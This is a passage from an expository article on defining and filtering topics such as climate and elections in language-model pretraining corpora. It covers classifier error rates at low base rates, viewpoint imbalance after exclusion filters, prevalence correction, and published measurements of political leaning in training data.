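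Under the rules, labellers had to mark doubtful sentences as negative. But when Varini and colleagues combined the labels, they counted a sentence as positive if even one of the four labellers had accepted it. Requiring all four to agree would have given a much stricter definition from the same labels.

The table compares two keyword lists with BERT, a small language model that the team trained to recognise climate sentences. Each cell gives precision, then recall. The BERT results are from the version with the best combined score on each test.

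| Method | Web claims | Company filings | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six keywords | 100%, 20% | 100%, 74% | 100%, 30% |
| 771 keywords from glossaries | 59%, 85% | 28%, 100% | 17%, 91% |
| BERT | 92%, 76% | 100%, 90% | 89%, 73% |

These percentages imply that the short list flagged about 10 of the 300 Wikipedia test sentences and the long list about 177. The labellers had accepted 33. BERT flagged about 27, most of them correctly, and could recognise sentences that contained no glossary term, such as some about Antarctic ice loss. The results for company filings may not hold for filings in general, because the team used an earlier version of BERT to choose the test sentences.

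Later classifiers do better. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies and found that models trained to identify climate text now achieve near-perfect scores. It also found that simple keyword methods often do surprisingly well, and that many experiments use clean, balanced test sets. The models may therefore be relying on a few distinctive words, and a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a filter would find the Le Bourget sentence on the open web.

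### Climate corpora and institutional text

The corpus for ClimateGPT, an earlier family of climate language models, combined several definitions of relevance. Thulke, Gao and colleagues (2024) started with about 300 billion tokens that the company Erasmus.AI had compiled from sources on climate, humanitarian issues and science. They picked out high-quality sources such as scientific papers and added reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They then filtered the text with keywords and topic classification. They also added hand-curated collections, including open-access research, reports from bodies such as the World Bank, and news of extreme weather. The final climate corpus had 4.2 billion tokens.

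For the weather news, a classifier sorted articles into 19 categories, such as drought and wildfire, or marked them as irrelevant. The team dropped articles with uncertain scores. The drought report from the table would probably have passed, since articles in this part of the corpus only had to cover an extreme weather event.

Thulke and colleagues also removed sources on politics, crime, sport, entertainment and fiction, hoping to limit opinion pieces and irrelevant information. This probably removed some reporting on climate legislation. They still wanted to cover climate politics, describing the debate over climate action as "deeply political" and adding text on the UN's development goals partly for that reason. The resulting corpus probably contains more about climate politics from international organisations than from political journalists.

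Newer climate corpora can be much larger but still rely on documents from institutions. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science*, built one of 78 billion tokens. Its core consists of climate assessments and policy documents from 17 organisations, including the IPCC, the conservation group WWF and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC. The team kept these documents whole, trained a fastText classifier on them and used it to search general web text. They then added more pages from the websites that appeared most often in the results.

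This procedure probably amplifies its own bias. A classifier trained on assessment reports will tend to score similar pages highly, and sites with many such pages then contribute even more text. A farmer's blog about failing wells could be highly relevant and still be left out at both steps. Shi and colleagues filtered academic papers and patents differently, using words that are unusually common in climate texts.

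*Climate-ModernBERT* (Yu, Raj and colleagues, September 2026) used a much looser definition for its web text. It searched FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that score well for educational value, and accepted any page with at least one of 166 terms. Deduplication left 2.59 million documents, or about 5 billion tokens. The terms include "methane" and "drought", so the drought report and a chemistry lesson on methane would both qualify, though ClimaText's rules could exclude them. The heat-pump advertisement would probably not be in FineWeb-Edu at all, because an advertisement is unlikely to score well for educational value.

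Yu and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of climate text are most useful for training. They continued training a 150-million-parameter model separately on the web pages, on 1.28 billion tokens of mainly academic text that included an archive of climate news, and on 140 million tokens of text written by a language model. They then tested each version on nine climate tasks.

Without the extra training, the model's average score was 73.5 out of 100. After the first phase of training, it scored 75.3 with academic text, 73.4 with synthetic text, 73.2 with web text and 74.0 with all three together. After a second phase, the single-source models scored 74.4 to 74.5. The best score, 76.3, came from training a separate model on each source and averaging their parameters. Leaving out the academic model lowered this score by 4.0 points, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by 1.5.

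The researchers conclude that academic text is the most useful of the three, but the evidence is moderate. Average scores typically varied by one or two points between runs, and about half of the improvement from 73.5 to 76.3 came from a single test on the effects of severe weather. Most of the tests also consist of corporate reports and policy documents, which may favor models trained on formal text. Because the team tried only one keyword list, it's unclear whether the web text did less well because of its style or because the list let in irrelevant pages.

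### Three tiers for congressional newsletters

A political science study from October 2026 provides a detailed election filter. In *Frankly Speaking*, Robinette, Barsky and colleagues (2026) examined how members of the US Congress write about election integrity in their official email newsletters, comparing how Democrats and Republicans use words such as "integrity" and "fraud". The newsletters were not a pretraining corpus, but the same kind of filter could run on web pages.

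Relevant newsletters were selected in three tiers from an archive of 205,861. Each newsletter went into the first tier whose rule it met.

| Tier | Rule | Newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains any of 29 expert-chosen terms, such as "voter fraud" or "voter suppression" | 3,451 |
| 2 | Contains any of 41 further terms, such as "certify" or "absentee ballot", and has a similarity score above 0.3 | 6,047 |
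| 3 | Has a similarity score above 0.5, with no term required | 925 |

Removing three duplicates left 10,420 newsletters, or 5.1% of the archive. The 29 core terms alone would have produced a corpus a third that size.

To calculate similarity, the researchers wrote 19 short queries, such as "election security and ballot verification". A language model converted each query and each newsletter into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score of a newsletter d is its highest cosine similarity with any query q:

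s(d) = max over all q of (d · q) / (‖d‖ ‖q‖)

The fraction is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. A newsletter passes the filter if it resembles any one query, so adding queries can widen the filter but never narrow it.

The second tier needs a similarity score because its terms are ambiguous. A member of Congress may write in a newsletter about a programme to certify organic farms, or about collusion between companies, and the score should keep most such newsletters out. The filter also matches terms inside longer words, so "certify" matches "certifying". The researchers made an exception for "DRE", a type of voting machine, because those letters also occur in "hundred" and "address".

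The third tier, which used similarity, recovered 925 newsletters that keywords would have missed. Robinette and colleagues don't report how many of these were about election integrity, so we can't judge the tier's accuracy from that count. They acknowledge that some uses of their target words unrelated to elections remained, including "trust" in discussions of public land and blind trusts.

Election integrity is a narrower topic than elections. The lists contain "vote centers" and "absentee ballot" but not "polling place", so our polling notice might get in only through the third tier. The queries also lean towards fraud and security, and just one of the 19 mentions access to voting. The researchers warn that this may have admitted more Republican-style text.

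### Mention and main subject

A page can mention an election without being about it. Prompts that ask for a single label usually base it on the page's main subject. Huang and colleagues, for instance, instructed their teacher model to choose the one health topic that best reflected a document's main subject, and to treat the URL only as context. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), on a dataset of mathematical web text, describes a prompt that asks for the main topic from a list of six subjects and "Other". If the model answers with a subject that isn't on the list, the page is also labeled "Other".

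Under a main-subject rule, a long profile of a football club's owner would count as sport even if two paragraphs described the owner's failed campaign for mayor. The rule suits a selection filter, since most of the profile would be irrelevant to elections. An exclusion filter with the same rule would leave both paragraphs in the corpus. A developer who wants a model to learn nothing about that campaign needs a criterion based on mentions, which will also remove many pages that are mainly about other things.

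The amount of text being judged also matters. For *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), one of the researchers checked 750 sentences against the topics of the Wikipedia articles they came from. Of these, 134 (17.9%) gave no usable evidence of the topic. Some were about a different topic, and others were too general or incomplete.

Varini and colleagues found a much larger gap when they tried to save work by labelling whole articles. They used the links between Wikipedia articles to select 715 on climate change, and treated every sentence in them as climate text. A BERT model trained on these labels found all the climate sentences in the Wikipedia test, but only 23% of the sentences it flagged were about climate. Half of the 300 test sentences came from the climate articles, but the labellers accepted only 33 of the 300 as climate text, so they must have rejected at least 78%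 of the sentences from those articles.

The two studies applied different standards. ClimaText required a sentence to discuss climate change itself, so a sentence about the members of a climate panel might fail even if it pointed clearly to the topic of its article. In response, Varini and colleagues hand-labelled another 6,000 sentences, which software selected because its model was least sure about them. Only 319 were about climate change.

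A filter that works on passages could remove two paragraphs about a mayoral campaign from a profile and keep the rest. But it would also lose context, and might classify a paragraph that calls the contest "the race" as sport if the sentence that names the office is in another passage.

### Topic and stance

Relevance doesn't depend on opinion, so ClimaText's examples of climate text include both a complaint about "alarmist computer models" and a report of melting ice. Identifying political leaning is a separate task, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses a dedicated classifier for it. Some harm filters also have their own political categories.

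Stance can still affect a relevance filter through wording. In the 2021 newsletters, 64% of Republican uses of "integrity" were part of the phrase "election integrity", compared with 17% of Democratic uses. Democrats more often wrote "the integrity of our elections". A filter that searched only for the shorter phrase would find a larger share of the Republican text on the same subject. (Robinette and colleagues measured these shares after filtering, and "election integrity" was one of their core terms, so the gap in the full archive may be smaller.)

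Other terms may have the opposite effect. The 29 core terms include "voter suppression" and the name of the For the People Act, a voting bill that Democrats sponsored. Republicans sent 52.4% of the newsletters in the final corpus, but judging whether the filter treated the parties equally would require knowing how often each party wrote about elections in the whole archive.

Prompts can introduce the same problem. If a developer asks for pages on "attacks on voting rights", a labeller may accept an article against identity checks more readily than one in favour of them. A request for pages on "rules about who may vote and how" is less likely to have this effect.

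### Time, place and language

Definitions often limit a topic to a period or place, sometimes implicitly. ClimaText includes climate change in any period of Earth's history, such as cooling after ancient volcanic eruptions. Thulke and colleagues concentrated on sources from the previous eight years. They also removed reports of expected weather, since the events might never happen. Their limits make sense for a model that answers questions about recent climate events, but they would leave out most news coverage of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. If a developer used the same limits in a filter meant to remove climate text, that older coverage would stay in the corpus.

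Lists of terms also date quickly. In the newsletters, "stolen" at first referred to things like passports and identities, and it didn't become common in discussions of elections until 2021. Place matters just as much. The newsletter filter's terms include American bills, court decisions and voting-machine manufacturers, so they would match few pages about an election in Kenya.

An English-only filter can remove most local reporting on a topic. When Thulke and colleagues collected news of extreme weather, they found that 97% of the articles from Peru were not in English and 78% of the 2023 articles from Colombia were in Spanish. They translated articles from 19 languages into English, which let the text pass the English-language filter they used elsewhere in the corpus.

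Translation preserves many of a page's facts but can change whether the page matches a definition of relevance. The Spanish word *clima*, for example, can mean climate or weather. If a translator chooses "weather" in an article about rising temperatures, an English keyword filter for climate may miss the article.

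## What errors do when the topic is rare

When a topic is rare, an accurate filter with a sound definition can still flag more off-topic pages than on-topic ones. If the filter also detects one side of a debate better than the other, it can reverse the balance of opinion in the remaining text.

An invented corpus shows both effects. It has one billion documents, of which five million are about elections. Three million of these support side A in a dispute over voting rules, and two million support side B. The filter's recall is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, perhaps because the teacher labelled more examples written in A's vocabulary. The filter also flags 1% of the 995 million documents on other subjects (its false-positive rate).

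### Precision and the share left behind

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The filter correctly flags a share πr of the corpus and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The filter flags 2.85 million documents from A and 1.60 million from B, for an overall recall of 0.89. It also flags 9.95 million unrelated documents, so 31% of the 14.4 million flagged documents are about elections.

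If the developer excludes everything flagged, some election text remains. Its share of the new corpus is the missed documents divided by all the unflagged ones:

residual share = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Here 0.55 million of the 985.6 million remaining documents are about elections, a residual share of 0.056%. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for medical tests. In the terms used in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, precision is the positive predictive value and the residual share is one minus the negative predictive value.

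The next table keeps recall at 0.89 and the false-positive rate at 1%, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision | Residual share after exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 90.8% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 47.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 30.9% | 0.056% |
| 0.1% | 8.2% | 0.011% |

When the topic is rare, exclusion cuts its share to roughly a ninth of the original level, however poor the filter's precision. Exclusion also removes 1% of unrelated text, or 9.95 million documents, and these losses are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. If most of those documents concern shareholder votes and student councils, the corpus could lose much of what it had on those subjects.

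### How a majority reverses

Before filtering, documents from A outnumbered those from B by 1.5 to 1. If a developer uses the filter to exclude documents, 0.15 million from A and 0.40 million from B remain, so B outnumbers A by 2.7 to 1. If the developer uses the same filter to select documents, 2.85 million from A and 1.60 million from B remain, which raises A's majority to 1.8 to 1.

A modest gap in recall changes the ratio of A to B much more in what an exclusion filter leaves than in what a selection filter keeps. Selection multiplies the original ratio by the ratio of the recalls, 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while exclusion multiplies it by the ratio of the miss rates, 0.05/0.20, or one quarter.

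A better filter can make the remaining documents more lopsided. With recall of 0.99 for A and 0.95 for B, only 130,000 election documents would remain after exclusion, but B would outnumber A by 3.3 to 1. Recall gaps of this size are realistic. The political-leaning classifier in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found 59% of left-leaning news articles and 75% of right-leaning ones.

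### What a stricter threshold changes

Suppose the developer raises the threshold, so that recall drops to 0.60 and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The filter now flags 3 million election documents and about 1 million others, and precision rises to 75%. But it misses 2 million election documents, nearly four times as many as before, and after exclusion these missed documents make up 0.20% of the remaining corpus. The stricter threshold might suit selection, but it would make exclusion much less effective.

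Raising the threshold doesn't always improve precision. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, in several pretraining corpora. In C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, it flagged only 0.07% of documents. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it had scored above 0.9. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and musicians' names. When real examples are this rare, the highest scores can go to odd pages that happen to contain many of the right words.

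### Why precision on a test set doesn't carry over

A random sample contains few pages on a rare topic, so people who build test sets often keep every rare example and discard many of the common ones, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) notes. With the same error rates, our filter would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set split evenly between elections and other subjects, but it has a precision of 31% on the corpus.

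Anyone who knows the base rate can convert one figure into the other, because

precision / (1 − precision) = (π / (1 − π)) × (r / f)

On the balanced test set, the filter correctly flags 89 documents for each one it flags wrongly. The corpus has 199 unrelated documents for each election document, so the ratio there falls to 89/199, or 0.45 correct flags for each wrong one.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with a detector that looked for US economic announcements by finding sudden moves in share-index futures. They checked its results against official release dates. On the central bank's meeting dates, all of which had announcements, its precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had announcements, precision was 91%. On a wider set of business days, where the base rate was 10.5%, it fell to 18%. Averaging the first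 two results would have led a user to expect 95.5% on the wider set, while the precision formula predicted 17.7%. The detector's false-positive rate was about 36%, which could not be measured on the meeting dates because every one had an announcement.

Web crawls can produce even lower figures. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, ran a classifier for 224 languages on about 100 billion web documents. Its median F1 was 96.8% on clean test sets. In the crawl, annotators checked a selection of the languages and found that a median of 5.5% of the sentences labelled as a given language were in that language. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English that used the word "essay" at least three times, because the classifier used short letter sequences and "ess" is common in Oromo.

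The conversion is also accurate only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same on new data. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested this with a classifier that finds signs of poor design in automated software workflows. Precision was 88% on a balanced benchmark, which implies 46% by the formula if one case in ten is positive. On a separate historical set, where 31.5% of cases were positive, the formula predicted 78%, but measured precision was 72% because the false-positive rate had risen from 9.5% to 14.9%.

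For a rare topic, small test sets measure the false-positive rate too loosely to give a useful estimate of precision. If a filter makes no mistakes on 500 unrelated pages, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. With our base rate and a recall of 0.89, precision could then be anywhere from 43% to 100%.

### Correcting a measured share

Some developers only want to know how much election text a corpus contains. The share of documents flagged is a bad estimate of this, as Rogan and Gladen showed for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Our filter flags 1.44% of the corpus, nearly three times the true 0.5%. The flagged share p equals πr + (1 − π)f, and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

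π = (p − f) / (r − f)

With the example's figures, (0.0144 − 0.01) / (0.89 − 0.01) recovers 0.005, or 0.5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to judgments by language models and shows that an uncorrected share is too high for anything rare and too low for anything common. False positives and misses cancel out when the true share is f / (f + 1 − r), which is 8.3% for our filter. Below that level, the filter overstates the amount of election text.

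The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the developer estimated the false-positive rate at 0.8%, the corrected share would be 0.73%. At 1.2% it would be 0.27%, and at 1.5% it would be negative. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%, which the estimator corrects to 2.4%. But the false-positive rate came from testing only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and it would have been below zero if two of the 32 had tested positive.

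Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into off-topic pages, because their error rate accounts for most of the uncertainty when the topic is rare. With 1,000 labelled off-topic pages, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives our election estimate a margin of about ±0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the share itself. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 points would take about 49,000 such pages. Hand-labelling about 19,000 random pages would achieve the same margin without the filter, so below a certain base rate, correcting a filter's count takes more labelling than counting a random sample.

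Comparisons between groups need separate error rates for each group. Suppose an analyst knows which flagged documents are from A and which are from B, and has removed the false positives, but divides both counts by the overall recall of 0.89. The estimates are 3.2 million for A and 1.8 million for B, so the ratio still appears to be 1.8 to 1. If the true counts were 2.3 million for A and 2.5 million for B, the same procedure would wrongly put A ahead.

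Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. In Fiedler's simulations, when the two sets of error rates differed enough, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

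### Why a larger corpus doesn't help

If the filter missed the same proportion of documents from each side, chance might favour one side slightly in a sample of 100 documents, but hardly at all among millions. An imbalance caused by mistakes linked to dialect, genre or viewpoint does not average out as the corpus grows. A corpus ten times larger than our example would have ten times as much election text left after exclusion, and the ratio would still be 2.7 to 1 in favour of B.

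Survey researchers have a formula for this. Suppose n of N documents end up in a set, and someone uses the set to estimate A's share of all N. Then

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

where σ measures how mixed the documents are and ρ is the correlation between belonging to A and ending up in the set. In our example N is the five million election documents, σ is 0.49 and ρ is 0.23 for the flagged documents. A's true share is 60%, and its share of the flagged documents is 64%, an error of 4 points. For the unflagged documents ρ is −0.23, the same size with the opposite sign, but A's share is 27%, an error of 33 points. The error is larger because the unflagged documents are a much smaller fraction of the total.

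In a large population, even a tiny correlation between people's answers and whether they take part in a survey can matter. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people, and by May it overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar problem in a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The average correlation between supporting Donald Trump and being in the survey was only −0.0044, yet the 4,222 Texas respondents estimated Trump's vote in the state about as accurately as 19 randomly chosen voters would have.

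Pretraining filters make linked errors. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. In a separate test on African American Language alone, 12 of the 16 were also more likely to keep tweets than hip-hop lyrics.

When a classifier's errors are linked to other variables, they can also create patterns that aren't there. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) studied 448,000 comments on news sites with a toxicity classifier that was 92% accurate but over-flagged comments disclosing the writer's race or ethnicity. Based on its labels, comments with more likes seemed slightly less toxic, but this relationship did not appear in the human labels. The researchers also reviewed 48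 studies that used text classifiers and found that only one had corrected for such errors.

### When filters follow one another

If successive filters make independent errors, a document's chance of passing all of them is the product of its chances of passing each one. The table adds a second election filter with the same error rates as the first and assumes that the two filters' errors are independent within each side and among unrelated documents. Counts are in millions.

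| Documents flagged by | A flagged | B flagged | Unrelated flagged | Precision | A left | B left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 2.85 | 1.60 | 9.95 | 31% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Both filters | 2.71 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 98% | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Either filter | 2.99 | 1.92 | 19.80 | 20% | 0.0075 | 0.08 |

A developer selecting election text would probably keep only pages that both filters flag, which nearly eliminates unrelated pages but raises A's majority to 2.1 to 1. A developer excluding election text would drop every page that either filter flags. Very little election text remains, but B outnumbers A in it by almost 11 to 1, and the corpus loses twice as many unrelated documents as it would with one filter.

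If the two filters made exactly the same mistakes, the second would change nothing. Real filters fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent errors, and those that share training labels are probably closer to this extreme. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance, and more accurate models agreed more. This is only indirect evidence for filters, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, and a second filter's value depends instead on how often both models fail on the same page. Still, the result suggests that choosing teachers from different companies won't make their errors independent.

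Combining filters is more likely to help when they examine different features of a page. Caswell and colleagues followed their letter-based classifier with a check for known words in each language. For Oromo, this raised precision from 5% to 78%, because an English sentence about essays contains few Oromo words. For Swiss German, precision stayed at 2%. Both the word check and the letter-based classifier work poorly when a language shares much of its vocabulary with a more common relative.

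Errors can also stop being independent when developers pool groups that the filters treat differently. In the table, the two filters err independently within each side, and each misses 11% of election documents overall. Multiplying 11% by 11% predicts that 60,500 documents will escape both, but 87,500 do. Documents from B are more likely to escape the first filter, so they make up a larger share of what reaches the second, which also misses them more often. A filter's recall on a random sample therefore overstates its recall on documents that an earlier filter missed.

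Small biases in the same direction add up across a pipeline. Suppose each of five general filters keeps 95% of pages in mainstream English and 90% of pages in a minority dialect. If their errors are independent, 77% of the mainstream pages and 59% of the dialect pages survive, so the dialect's share of the corpus falls by almost a quarter. If all five filters rejected the same pages, the survival rates would stay at 95% and 90%, and the dialect's share would fall much less.

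## What corpus measurements show about topics, political leaning and quality filters

In published counts of web corpora, politics makes up about 2% to 8% of the text, and the category nearest to climate can make up less than 0.1%. Much of this variation comes from how each study defines its topics. Researchers have also measured the political leaning of pretraining text, and have found that quality filters can change the mix of topics considerably, even though their criteria don't mention topics.

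### How much text there is on a topic

In *FineFineWeb*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) sorted a deduplicated copy of FineWeb, a large public collection of English web pages, into 67 subjects. They retrieved pages in three rounds and published the number of tokens found in each round. The table shows a selection of these counts, in billions.

| Subject | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
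| Atmospheric science | 2.80 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 3.16 |
| Weapons science | 0.08 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 3.54 |
| Environmental science | 56.98 | 1.48 | 0.92 | 59.37 |
| Politics | 79.52 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 80.70 |
| Public administration | 100.13 | 5.54 | 0.72 | 106.39 |
| "Artistic" | 178.25 | 5.79 | 3.75 | 187.80 |
| News | 328.47 | 12.37 | 11.34 | 352.18 |
| All 67 subjects | 4,010.76 | 206.51 | 208.02 | 4,425.30 |

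The team first had GPT-4 label the million most common websites in FineWeb by subject. A 7-billion-parameter language model then labelled pages from those sites. For each subject, the team trained a fastText classifier on half a million pages about the subject and half a million about other things, and used it to search all of FineWeb for candidate pages. A slower BERT model, trained on labels from a 72-billion-parameter model, then filtered the candidates.

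For the second and third rounds, the team retrained the fastText classifiers on earlier examples and on pages that BERT had accepted or rejected, then used them to search FineWeb again. The team didn't retrain BERT, so the extra rounds could recover pages that fastText had missed but couldn't correct BERT's mistakes. If BERT wrongly accepted some kind of page, the next classifiers would be trained to select more pages like it.

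The two later rounds supplied 9% of all the tokens. They supplied only 1.5% of the politics text and 11% of the atmospheric science, but 98% of the weapons science. It is unclear from the counts alone whether the first search missed nearly everything about weapons or the second found a large group of pages that BERT wrongly accepted. A developer who stopped after one round would have concluded that FineWeb contains almost nothing on weapons science.

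The counts come without error rates, which matter most for the smallest subjects. Atmospheric science has 6.5 million of the 6.5 billion documents in the table. If the classifiers wrongly assigned one in a thousand of the other documents to it, false matches could make up the entire 6.5 million.

Neither climate nor elections is among the 67 subjects in *FineFineWeb*. Climate text is probably spread across atmospheric science, environmental science, politics, economics and news, so the figure of 3.16 billion tokens doesn't measure it. Politics makes up 1.8% of the tokens in *FineFineWeb* but 7.9% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled with WebOrganizer. The two corpora started from different text and use different categories. WebOrganizer's broad politics category includes text that *FineFineWeb* could put under public administration, law, sociology or news.

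### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, measures political leaning in four pretraining corpora. Olmo 3 was trained mainly on Dolma 3, with Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered corpus, used for the last tenth of its pretraining computation. RefinedWeb was used to train Falcon2, and the Pile was used to train Pythia. The researchers chose three model families whose training data don't overlap, so that a common source couldn't explain a common leaning.

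They drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the others. They left out code and mathematics subsets, then removed non-English documents. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each remaining document as left, right or neutral. The models were prompted to look for partisan vocabulary, policy positions and one-sided coverage.

If one model chose "neutral" and the other chose a side, the document got the partisan label, which favours recall over precision. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label counted. The prompt defines left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative, so the study measures leaning in American terms, even for pages about other countries.

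| Corpus | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all four. The imbalance is larger in two datasets from Olmo 3's later training as a chat assistant, with left-to-right ratios of 6.3 and 4.5, although less than 3% of the documents in either are partisan.

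About 94% of Dolma 3 counts as neutral, but neutral text can still be about politics. The researchers grouped 30,000 neutral documents from their datasets by subject, and one cluster of 658 covered government and elections. A balanced campaign report would belong in that cluster, as would our polling notice. The partisan share therefore understates the amount of political text.

### Adjusting the ratio for the classifier's errors

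The two-model classifier misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the raw ratio is probably too low. A rough correction multiplies each share by precision to remove false matches, then divides it by recall to add back missed documents. Ceron and colleagues used two test sets, which give slightly different results for Dolma 3.

| Test set | Left: precision, recall | Right: precision, recall | Adjusted shares (left, right) | Adjusted ratio |
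|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsLean, news articles | 83%, 59% | 80%, 75% | 5.4%, 2.3% | 2.3 |
| StancePol, training documents | 97%, 81% | 85%, 89% | 4.6%, 2.1% | 2.2 |

On NewsLean, for example, the left-leaning share is 3.84% × 0.83 / 0.59, or 5.4%. Both adjusted ratios are far outside the published interval of 1.73 to 1.82, because that interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the classifier's errors.

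The adjusted figures are only rough estimates, because precision on a test set rarely carries over to a corpus with a different base rate. Neutral articles make up 39% of the NewsLean test set, and the classifier gave 14% of them partisan labels. The StancePol test of leaning contains no neutral articles. This error rate must be much lower in Dolma 3, since only 6% of all its documents received a partisan label, but nobody measured it.

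If the classifier mislabelled even 2% of neutral documents as partisan, these errors would make up nearly a third of its partisan labels. Removing them from the raw counts would raise the left-to-right ratio to about 2.4 if they were evenly split between left and right. If they were all labelled left, the ratio would drop to about 0.9, meaning slightly more documents leaned right than left. Such one-sided errors seem unlikely, so the finding that more documents lean left than right is more reliable than the exact ratio.

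The researchers also used web addresses to check the direction of the political leaning. They classed 74 of 94 popular US news outlets as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning, based on human labels for the outlets' articles. Documents from the left-leaning outlets make up 1.09% of Dolma 3, and those from the right-leaning outlets 0.20%. This agrees with the classifier, but the list has nearly four left-leaning outlets for each right-leaning one. The paper describes the check as independent of the classifier in one place and as restricted to documents with partisan labels in another.

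### Positions on environmental protection

The study's closest item to climate is environmental protection, defined as climate action, green energy and regulation of emissions. GPT-5.4 mini classified documents as supporting, opposing or taking no position on this and seven other policies. Two human annotators agreed more on the environmental item than on any other, with a kappa of 0.89. On the documents they labelled, the model had 79% precision and 85% recall for this item.

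In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. In the Pile sample, 1,061 supported it and 313 opposed it, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. The ratio was 4.0 to 1 for Dolma and 4.8 to 1 for Dolmino, though the headings in that part of the paper refer to the versions used for the earlier Olmo 2. Only 0.5% of documents in the RefinedWeb sample and 0.8% in the Pile sample took a position on the issue.

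An exclusion filter for climate would therefore remove far more text in favour of climate action than against it, even with equal recall for both sides. In that case, the remaining text would still favour climate action by almost four to one. If the filter instead removed 95% of supporting documents and 80% of opposing ones, as in the invented election example, about 42 supporting and 43 opposing documents from the RefinedWeb sample would remain.

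### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the training text with the positions of the models. They used 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They tested each statement in 72 combinations of wording and instructions and collected 30 answers to each, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. From these they calculated a score between −1 (consistent opposition) and 1 (consistent support) for each of the eight policies. For the training text, the score was

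(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

which gives 0.59 for environmental protection in RefinedWeb.

Each policy has two scores, one for the text and one for the model, and the correlation r measures how closely the eight pairs of scores follow a straight line. It was 0.92 for Dolma 3 and the Olmo 3 base model, 0.88 for RefinedWeb and Falcon2, and 0.88 on average over seven pairings of models and datasets. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

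With only eight policies, even the strong results are imprecise. The interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The wording of the policies also makes high correlations easier to get. Four are phrased so that support is left-leaning, such as expanded social welfare, and four so that support is right-leaning, such as restrictions on migration. Two left-leaning sources will therefore tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the others, which raises the correlation between them.

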